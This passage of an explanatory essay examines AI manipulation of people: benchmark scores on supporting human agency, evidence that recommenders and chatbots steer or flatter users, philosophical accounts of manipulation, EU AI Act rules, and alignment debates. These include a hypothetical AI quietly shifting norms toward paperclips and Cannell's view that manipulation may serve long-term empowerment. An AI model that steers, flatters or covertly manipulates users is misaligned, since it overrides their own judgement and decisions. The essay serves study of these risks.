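An assistant can also weaken someone's control over a decision by omission, such as by not correcting a mistake. In *HumanAgencyBench*, Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) tested how well 20 models support human agency, which they define as a person's capacity to shape their future deliberately through their own actions. They used a language model to write 500 user messages for each of six kinds of support and another model to score the replies.

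| What the test rewards | Average score |
|---|---|
| Asking about missing information before answering | 12.8% |
| Accepting a user's unusual values | 41.6% |
| Correcting a false statement the user hasn't asked about | 30.7% |
| Leaving important life decisions to the user | 38.7% |
| Guiding a student without giving away the answer | 30.5% |
| Declining to become a user's partner or professional adviser | 37.2% |

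The test of unusual values comes closest to measuring steering. In a typical case, a user cares more about something odd, such as palindromic numbers, than about money, and has to choose between them. A model loses marks if it pushes the user towards the money. Anthropic's models, which did best overall, did worst on this test, with an average of 23%. OpenAI's models averaged 21% on leaving important decisions to the user, but individual models ranged from 2% to 49%. More capable models didn't consistently do better across the benchmark.

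The scores depend on contestable judgements about what supports a person's agency. In the decision tests, the user explicitly asks the model to decide, often because she is under stress, and the model loses marks if it does. She might reasonably feel that a refusal overrides her choice. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge such trade-offs. They had 468 people mark a sample of the replies. The marking model agreed moderately well with the people's average scores, and better than individual people agreed with the average of the others.

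A low score on these tests isn't evidence that a model has learned to steer people, because a model may answer without asking a question for another reason, such as saving the user time. The tests also cover only single replies from models released in 2024 and 2025, so they would miss an assistant that gradually changes what someone wants over months of use.

### What the studies add up to

Researchers have found evidence for each part of the process, but nobody has yet traced all of it in one system with real people. Feeds and chatbots can change people's attitudes and decisions, sometimes without their noticing. The effects on political attitudes have been small, and switching off a familiar algorithm had no detectable effect on them. Training can also teach systems to exploit people's reactions. Wen and colleagues' work with human raters suggests this, and the simulations show it in more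 detail.

The evidence is weakest for the claim that changing people's opinions or choices earns a system more reward. Kasirzadeh and Evans, Carroll and colleagues, and Williams and colleagues all built this assumption into their simulated users. In studies with real people, Piccardi and colleagues found that warmer or cooler feelings about the other party made no significant difference to engagement, and Rahman and colleagues found that their chatbot's greater influence didn't improve its ratings. Neither study was designed to detect small or slow effects, so these results make such an incentive less likely but don't rule it out.

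Flattery doesn't depend on that connection, because a flattering answer gets its rating within seconds, even if the user's opinions never change. So we should expect systems trained on human responses to learn flattery more easily than long campaigns to change what people want, and the evidence so far fits this. Flattery can still change people's decisions, for example if a user tempted by drugs takes the chatbot's encouragement seriously.

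A platform could test for steering more directly by training two recommenders on the same data, one in the usual way and one that isn't rewarded for clicks it gains by changing users' tastes. It could then randomly assign users to one of the two and compare the groups' tastes after several months. If the ordinary recommender moved people further towards tastes that produce more clicks, that would be good evidence that it had learned to steer them. Outside researchers can't run this experiment without the platform's help, because they can't train its recommender or choose who gets which version.

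## What separates manipulation from legitimate influence

A recommender could steer its users without wronging them. A doctor who spends an hour explaining a scan so that her patient won't insist on a dangerous operation is also steering him, and few people would object. People would object if she dissuaded him with an invented story about a patient who died. Philosophers have studied this difference seriously only since the late 1970s, and they still disagree about what makes the two kinds of influence different.

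The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) lists ten tactics that people ordinarily call manipulative, including guilt trips, nagging, exaggeration and making someone doubt her own judgement. A good account of manipulation has to cover such varied tactics without condemning every appeal to emotion. It also has to allow that manipulation is sometimes justified, since most philosophers would let an interrogator play on a bomber's emotions to find the bomb.

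### Getting round a person's reason

Manipulation differs from rational persuasion, but it doesn't seem to always bypass the target's reasoning. A man who gives in to a guilt trip, for example, has thought about what to do, and his guilt was one of the things he thought about. The clearest case of bypassing would be a subliminal advert that made people buy a drink without considering whether they wanted one, though real subliminal adverts probably have nothing like this power.

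Widening the account to any non-rational influence makes it too broad. A smoker may learn nothing new from a photograph of a diseased lung on a cigarette packet, and an employer learns very little about how a candidate usually dresses from a smart suit at an interview. Yet it would be odd to call either the photograph or the suit manipulative.

Other philosophers look at how the influence relates to the person's reasons. Moti Gorin describes manipulation as influence that deliberately fails to track reasons. Massimo Renzo says a manipulator intentionally interferes with someone's efforts to respond to her reasons, so that she does the wrong thing, or the right thing for the wrong reason. The victim can be reasoning throughout, and the manipulator usually depends on that reasoning. The difficulty, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, is that "reasons" has several meanings.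 If you lie to a gambler to keep him out of the casino, you move him towards what he has most reason to do, but you do it by making him believe in a reason that doesn't exist.

### Leading someone astray

*Manipulative Actions* (Noggle, 1996) compares beliefs, desires and emotions to levers with ideal settings. Beliefs should be true, and people should attend to the relevant ones. Desires should match what a person thinks she has most reason to do, and emotions should suit the situation. A person acts manipulatively when he tries to move one of these levers away from the setting that he himself considers ideal for the victim. In one example, Mary has to cancel a picnic. Paul dislikes her, so he tries to make Peter angry about the cancellation, although Paul knows that only disappointment is called for.

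This account explains why the same technique can be manipulative in one case and harmless in another. A speaker who describes starving children in vivid detail to make a listener as sad as she thinks he should be is using moral persuasion. If she gave the same description to make him too upset to read a contract, she would be manipulating him.

The account's weak point is that a racist who sincerely believes in the fears he spreads doesn't count as manipulating anyone. Noggle accepts this result and says we should condemn the man for his racism instead. He compares the case to that of a sincere flat-earther, whom we don't call a liar. Other philosophers judge influence by the settings that really are ideal, whatever the influencer thinks. The racist would then count as a manipulator, but people could also manipulate others without any way of knowing it.

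The trickery account also leaves out pressure, as when a teenager nags his parents for a phone without tricking them. Noggle has since argued that pressure works by getting people to act against their better judgement, which is also a kind of mistake. *Interpersonal Manipulation* calls trickery the most influential account of manipulation but argues that it fails where it matters most. The account fits software badly. A recommender trained on clicks has no standard for how angry its users ought to be, so it can't try to make them angrier than that. Michael Klenk instead describes a manipulator as not caring whether his methods reveal any reasons to the target, and this account would cover the recommender.

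### Hidden influence

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, which the person isn't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. This explains why people who discover the manipulation often say they feel like puppets. The definition is also popular with AI researchers. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), which tests an interface that warns users about manipulation, defines AI manipulation as covertly steering a user towards an objective hidden from them.

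The nagging teenager is a counterexample here too, because his parents know what he is doing. Defenders of the account reply that if the parents can't resist, he has coerced them, and if they can, they have given in for a bad reason. This is consistent, but it means that nagging, peer pressure and open guilt trips aren't manipulation. Hidden influence can also be innocent, as when a host dims the lights to help her guests relax and doesn't tell them why.

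### Using a person as a means

Kant held that we must never treat people merely as means. His best-known example is a man who borrows money by promising to repay it when he knows he can't. In "The Right to Lie" (1986), Christine Korsgaard turned Kant's principle into a test of whether the other person could assent to the way you are treating her. The lender can't assent to a false promise, because she doesn't know it is false. Coercion also fails the test, because the victim has no chance to refuse. In the meeting example, the woman can't assent to the slant in the assistant's message if she thinks she is reading a neutral description of the two days.

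Renzo adds that a manipulator uses the victim's own ability to reason as his tool. Claudia Mills similarly writes that manipulators treat reasons as "causal levers", so a bad reason will do as well as a good one. That is close to what Strawson called the objective attitude.

Manipulation for the victim's own good is harder to explain in these terms. Suppose Tonya has decided to leave an abusive partner, and her friend Irving plays on her emotions to stop her going back. He is serving her end rather than his own. Renzo replies that Irving still imposes an end on her, because he doesn't leave her free to decide whether and how to pursue it. Many people would say Irving did the right thing but should have used a more honest method if he had one. Nagging is also hard to explain, because parents whose son nags them know what he is doing and can refuse, so it seems to pass Korsgaard's test.

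The philosopher Sarah Buss argued in 2005 that respect for autonomy has little to do with why manipulation is wrong. Her argument has two parts:

1. A manipulated person still makes her own choice, and the manipulator usually counts on her doing so. Manipulation therefore doesn't take away her autonomy.
2. An autonomous person wouldn't reject all manipulation. It is a common and often valuable part of human life, and people could hardly fall in love without it.

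One objection to the first part is that false beliefs can stop people from achieving ends they have freely chosen, which looks like a loss of autonomy. An objection to the second is that the kinds of manipulation love requires may not be the wrongful kinds. Martin and Strudler agree with Buss that seduction is sometimes morally fine, but they still think autonomy helps explain why deception is wrong when it is.

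The example of love may depend on what the two people expect of each other. Greenspan connects what makes manipulation wrong to the terms of a relationship, which vary. Two people on a first date each know that the other is trying to make a good impression, as poker players know that their opponents bluff. The woman arranging a meeting has no such understanding with the assistant.

### Four hard cases

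A surgeon who wants to operate on the doctor's patient could truthfully tell him that growths like his kill people, and leave out that the operation is five times as dangerous. This is manipulative by Noggle's definition, because the surgeon knows the patient's fear will be out of proportion. If the first doctor tells him that one patient in twenty dies in the operation, his fear fits the facts. The doctor's wording may still affect him in a way he doesn't notice. There is some evidence that patients are less willing to have an operation when they hear its death rate instead of its survival rate. Even if the doctor gives both rates, she has to choose which to give first.

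When a country registers people as organ donors unless they opt out, registrations rise sharply, largely because changing a form takes effort. The default doesn't give anyone a false belief. Every form has some default, but that doesn't by itself justify the one officials choose. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of a passenger on a crowded train who deliberately bumps a rival for a job out through the closing doors, and who can't excuse himself by saying that some bumping was inevitable. Korsgaard's test is more useful here because it asks whether people had the chance to accept or reject the influence. People who have debated an opt-out law in public have had that chance, but customers have not when a company ticks the marketing consent box for them in advance.

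A charismatic teacher's students take up chemistry because they admire her, which isn't a reason to think chemistry worthwhile. Her influence isn't hidden, and she isn't leading them astray if she thinks the subject deserves their enthusiasm. Both points also apply to a cult leader who believes his own doctrine. The reasons-based accounts can distinguish the two because the teacher's students learn enough chemistry to judge it for themselves, and she can accept it if one of them decides to study history.

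**A choice the person would have made anyway.** Suppose the assistant sends its slanted message to ten women. Under the simpler formula given earlier, six would have picked Tuesday after a neutral message too, three switch from Thursday to Tuesday, and one picks Thursday regardless. *Manipulation in Politics* (Noggle 2021) describes manipulation as getting a person to do something she wasn't initially inclined to do, which excludes the six. But the assistant treated all ten alike and couldn't have told them apart. Noggle's 1996 definition concerns what the manipulator attempts, so it covers all ten, just as a lie is still a lie when nobody acts on it. Renzo's account could also cover any of the six who picked Tuesday because of the slant instead of for her own reasons.

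### Four features of manipulation by AI

In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) wanted to describe manipulation that no designer intended. They use four features, which the meeting example can illustrate.

| Feature | Meaning | In the slanted message |
|---|---|---|
| Incentive | Influencing people increases the system's reward | Present: slanting raises the score from 0.60 to 0.85 |
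| Intent | The system behaves as if it had planned the influence to serve its objective | Present in the steering planner, absent in the one that used a slanted template to save work |
| Covertness | The person is unaware of how the system is trying to influence her | Present, unless the message mentions the slant |
| Harm | The influence leaves her worse off than she would otherwise have been | Slight or none |

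An incentive to manipulate is neither necessary nor sufficient for manipulation. A system may never learn to act on the incentive, and an untrained system could in principle manipulate someone by chance. Carroll and colleagues still think incentives matter in practice, because they expect incentives to cause much of the manipulation that systems learn.

A definition of manipulation that leaves out intent would be too broad, since it would cover a system that did something manipulative once while trying out random actions. But including intent requires a way to measure it. Henry Ashton's basic definition of intent, which draws on criminal law, requires that the system had alternatives, could observe the result, foresaw it and benefited from it. To check for foresight, researchers need access to the system's world model, which is often only implicit in a language model.

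The team thinks manipulation probably has to be covert. They argue that influence a person knows about is persuasion if the person agrees to it and coercion if not. But few people know how a recommender was trained, and some don't know that one is running, so it is unclear how much ignorance makes an influence covert. Researchers can't simply ask users, because the question may suggest the answer. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) treats covertness as a good but sometimes counterproductive proxy for manipulation.

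Whether influence is harmful depends on values and on a baseline, as with changes in preferences. Some researchers avoid the problem by classing all intentional influence as manipulation, but that would include a program that orders mathematics exercises so that pupils learn more, which cannot work without influencing them. Carroll and colleagues suggest asking people in advance how they want a system to affect them, for example how much time they would like to spend on Facebook next month, and asking afterwards whether they approve of any change. However, a platform that earns money from the time people spend on it has a financial reason to ignore their answers.

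### What European law forbids

The European Union's AI Act has banned some manipulative systems since February 2025. The main ban, in Article 5, applies when all of these conditions hold:

1. The system uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
2. Their aim or effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
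3. People therefore make a decision they would not otherwise have made.
4. The decision causes significant harm to them or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

The slanted message fails the fourth condition, because a meeting on Tuesday harms nobody. A chatbot that learned to encourage a recovering addict to take drugs might well meet all four. Under the Act's preamble, a company needn't have intended the harm, and ordinary lawful advertising isn't manipulative in itself.

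The word "purposefully" is the hardest to apply to a machine. *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, written before the law was adopted, interprets it through incentive, intent and covertness. On this reading, a system has intent if its behaviour forms a systematic pattern that serves an objective, whether or not it reasons as people do. This would cover a recommender that had learned to manipulate people even though nobody designed it to.

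The third condition raises the problem of the ten women again. A regulator could prove with a randomised trial that the slant changes at least three choices in ten, but the trial wouldn't identify whose choices changed. A regulator can rely on group averages to fine a company under the Act, but a user who sued over her own decision would find the condition much harder to meet.

### Byrnes's argument from free will

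A rule that people enforce from outside needs only a workable definition. Steven Byrnes is looking for something more demanding, a notion of manipulation that a very capable AI would itself want to respect. In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, he argues that the ordinary notion may not do. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People picture a free choice as starting in the chooser's will, with no cause behind it.
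2. They recognise manipulation by tracing an action back to the will it started from. If Bob lies to Ahmed about what a button does and Ahmed presses it, they trace the press to Bob.
3. No such uncaused will exists. People's choices, and even their deepest desires, depend on their biology, their circumstances and what others do to them.
4. A very capable agent will come to have accurate beliefs and concepts, and its desires will be attached to those concepts.
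5. As its model of people improves, it will therefore find less and less sense in asking whether a choice was really the person's own, and a desire not to manipulate people may stop constraining it.

Byrnes supports the first premise by pointing out that people feel less free the better they can explain their own behaviour. Someone who learns that a hormone from her empty stomach makes her want food may feel that the hormone is partly controlling her. He limits the premise to mainstream Western culture. He illustrates the conclusion by comparing the agent to someone balancing a pile of rocks, who doesn't wonder whether she is letting the rocks express themselves.

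Byrnes expects a capable AI to plan its dealings with people using a model in which "manipulation" doesn't appear. He considers the objection that people manage perfectly well with confused ideas. For example, someone who sees the moon as following her when she walks at night can still plan a flight to it. Byrnes replies that she plans the flight with a different model of the moon.

He also describes a failure that doesn't depend on free will. People who become good at influencing others rarely stop, and they call it inspiration or leadership. Similarly, an AI with the goals of making paperclips and following social norms might gradually shift the norms in favour of paperclips while regarding this as helpful advice. Any vague rule is open to this kind of self-deception.

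His argument concerns a hypothetical AI with motivations modelled on the human brain's, and he declines to say whether it applies to language models.

### Whether a planner's own parts must leave each other alone

John Wentworth, another AI safety researcher, replied that a capable agent would need some notion of non-manipulation for its own use. A general planner breaks problems into smaller ones and hands them to different parts of itself. If the parts overwrote each other's goals whenever that helped them do their own jobs, the whole system would soon be useless for anything complicated. Any powerful planner must therefore have some way to stop its parts from manipulating each other, and Wentworth guesses that there is one natural way to do it. He calls the argument "frustratingly non-constructive" because it doesn't show what that way is.

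Byrnes answers with the example of someone who wants to look nice tonight and has ten minutes to dry her sweater. The only quick way is a hot dryer, which would shrink it. She doesn't give up on looking nice just to get the sweater dry. Byrnes thinks this is because no separate part of her mind cares only about drying, so she keeps the larger goal in mind while she works on the smaller one. Similarly, an AI would keep its supervisor's wishes in mind and drop any plan that would bother the supervisor. Byrnes says many people already treat this as the default approach.

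One commenter in the same discussion replied that people do get absorbed in small tasks and forget why they started. Another noted that people set reminders to buy food but never consider making themselves sick so that they will be hungrier and buy more. Nobody in the discussion could fully explain why people don't consider such plans.

Even if Wentworth is right, the parts of a planner have a shared standard that people lack. They all serve an overall goal, so a part has gone wrong if it damages that goal. Byrnes makes a similar point about an AI that wants paperclips. It has a simple reason to protect its goal, since changing it would mean fewer paperclips, whereas people are still working out what they want. A rule that keeps a planner's parts working toward its goal might therefore be of little use in deciding how to treat someone whose goals are unsettled.

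### Causes that are also reasons

Compatibilists would reject the first two premises as an account of what manipulation has to mean. The woman who avoids Thursdays because she takes her daughter swimming makes a choice that has a cause, and the cause is a good reason. An agent with a perfect model of her could predict that she will pick Tuesday, that she would accept Thursday if the swimming were cancelled, and that a slanted message would change her answer without giving her any reason to change it. So persuading her would still differ from bypassing her judgement even if the agent could predict her perfectly, and a better model would make the difference easier to detect.

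One of Byrnes's commenters proposed, roughly, that influence is manipulative if we can predict where the conversation will end without knowing anything about the listener. An AI that wants everyone to like pink ponies, and adjusts its arguments to each listener until they do, will get the same result from everyone, whereas the result of honest advice depends on the listener. The test needs care, because good advice about arithmetic should also lead everyone to the same answer.

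Byrnes doesn't deny that a confused idea can have a precise counterpart. He thinks arguing over whether the two are "really" the same is pointless, and asks whether the precise one would help. On that question, he objected that Max Harms's penalty for changing people's values would also discourage an AI from stating plain facts. Harms replied that the penalty was meant to cover only changes to what people value for its own sake. An AI could tell someone that a shop was closed, which would change their plans, but it shouldn't tell them harrowing stories about pigs to change how much they care about pigs. Byrnes then added a note that his criticism might be an overstatement, but he still doesn't know how to give a brain-like AI a goal that depends on such an abstract distinction.

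The compatibilist reply doesn't settle the pig example. Someone who cares more about pigs after learning from stories how farmers keep them may be responding to an excellent reason, but Harms would count those stories as interference. A compatibilist and Harms could both accept that manipulation is influence that doesn't work through reasons, and still disagree about whether an AI should tell the stories.

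### What the person would conclude on reflection

Another approach counts an AI's influence as advice if it leads someone towards what she would conclude by herself, given unlimited time and good conditions for thinking, and as manipulation if it leads her away from that conclusion. Byrnes thinks this is worth considering, but he wonders whether the conclusion is well defined, since a person might go mad if she reflected forever, and some people might never reach true beliefs. He also doesn't know how to train an AI to pursue something so abstract.

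A commenter described a related proposal from the Alignment Research Center. The AI would act only if the person's future selves approved on balance, counting the selves who would result from every action it could take. This would stop the AI from showing an advert so persuasive that anyone who saw it would want a world full of paperclips, because most of the future selves would never have seen the advert and would be appalled by the result.

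The answer depends on how much weight each future self gets. Suppose the AI could give someone an experience that raises her concern for cats, relative to dogs, by 1 point, and nothing could lower it. If the selves who have the experience and those who never do get equal weight, her concern should rise by 0.5. If the experience is so strange that the selves who have it get a weight of only 0.1, her concern should rise by 0.1. The commenter acknowledged that nobody has a good rule for setting the weights.

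It may be easier to ask which changes a person trusts in advance. Many people expect that they would enjoy heroin and want more, but they don't regard that future opinion as better informed than their present one, as they would if they expected to learn something. Another commenter called the trusted kind of change "legitimate". Byrnes preferred this word to "non-manipulative" but didn't consider it a precise definition. This test also leaves out people like the student who hates mathematics, who may distrust a change she would later be right to welcome.

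### Measuring empowerment instead

If nobody can define manipulation well enough, a designer could try to measure what it damages. Empowerment has a standard mathematical definition, which Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced in 2005:

empowerment = max over p(a) of I(A; S′),

where A is the person's action, S′ is the state that follows, I is the information that one carries about the other, and p(a) is any way of choosing among the actions. When every action has a certain result, it is the logarithm, to base 2, of the number of different states the person can bring about. The AI researcher Jacob Cannell argued in 2022 that an AI which maximised humanity's empowerment would need few other goals.

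In the meeting example, the woman can have the meeting on Tuesday or Thursday, so her empowerment is 1 bit. If the assistant refused to offer Thursday, her empowerment would fall to 0. If it slanted its message instead, she would be much more likely to pick Tuesday, but her empowerment would still be 1 bit because both days would remain open to her. Empowerment therefore measures the loss of an option but not influence over which option she takes.

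Maximising people's options could give an AI a reason to manipulate them. People often choose to give up options, for example by having children or entering a monastery, and the AI would have a reason to talk them out of it. Cannell accepts that manipulating people could sometimes be the best way to maximise their long-term potential. He thinks every approach to alignment faces this trade-off, as parents do with their children.

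Measures of agency can miss manipulation too. Abram Demski has suggested that we can recognise an agent when we can predict its results better than its steps, as with a chess grandmaster. Byrnes points out that if an AI brainwashed a man into loving paperclips, he could pursue them with great ingenuity and would still count as an agent by this test.

Moon and Boudreaux (2026), in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, measure the agency of groups. They track the size and membership of the smallest decisive coalitions, which are sets of participants who can settle a decision if they agree. Suppose a five-person committee decides by majority, so any three members can settle a question. If AI systems replace two of the people, there are still ten possible groups of three, but only one is entirely human. The measure reflects this change even if the committee makes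 the same decisions as before.

Their model also covers AI systems that control which options reach the people deciding. But suppose all five members are still human, and an AI adviser shows them every option while making one sound better than it is. The same coalitions can still settle the same questions, so counting who holds the votes would show no loss of agency.
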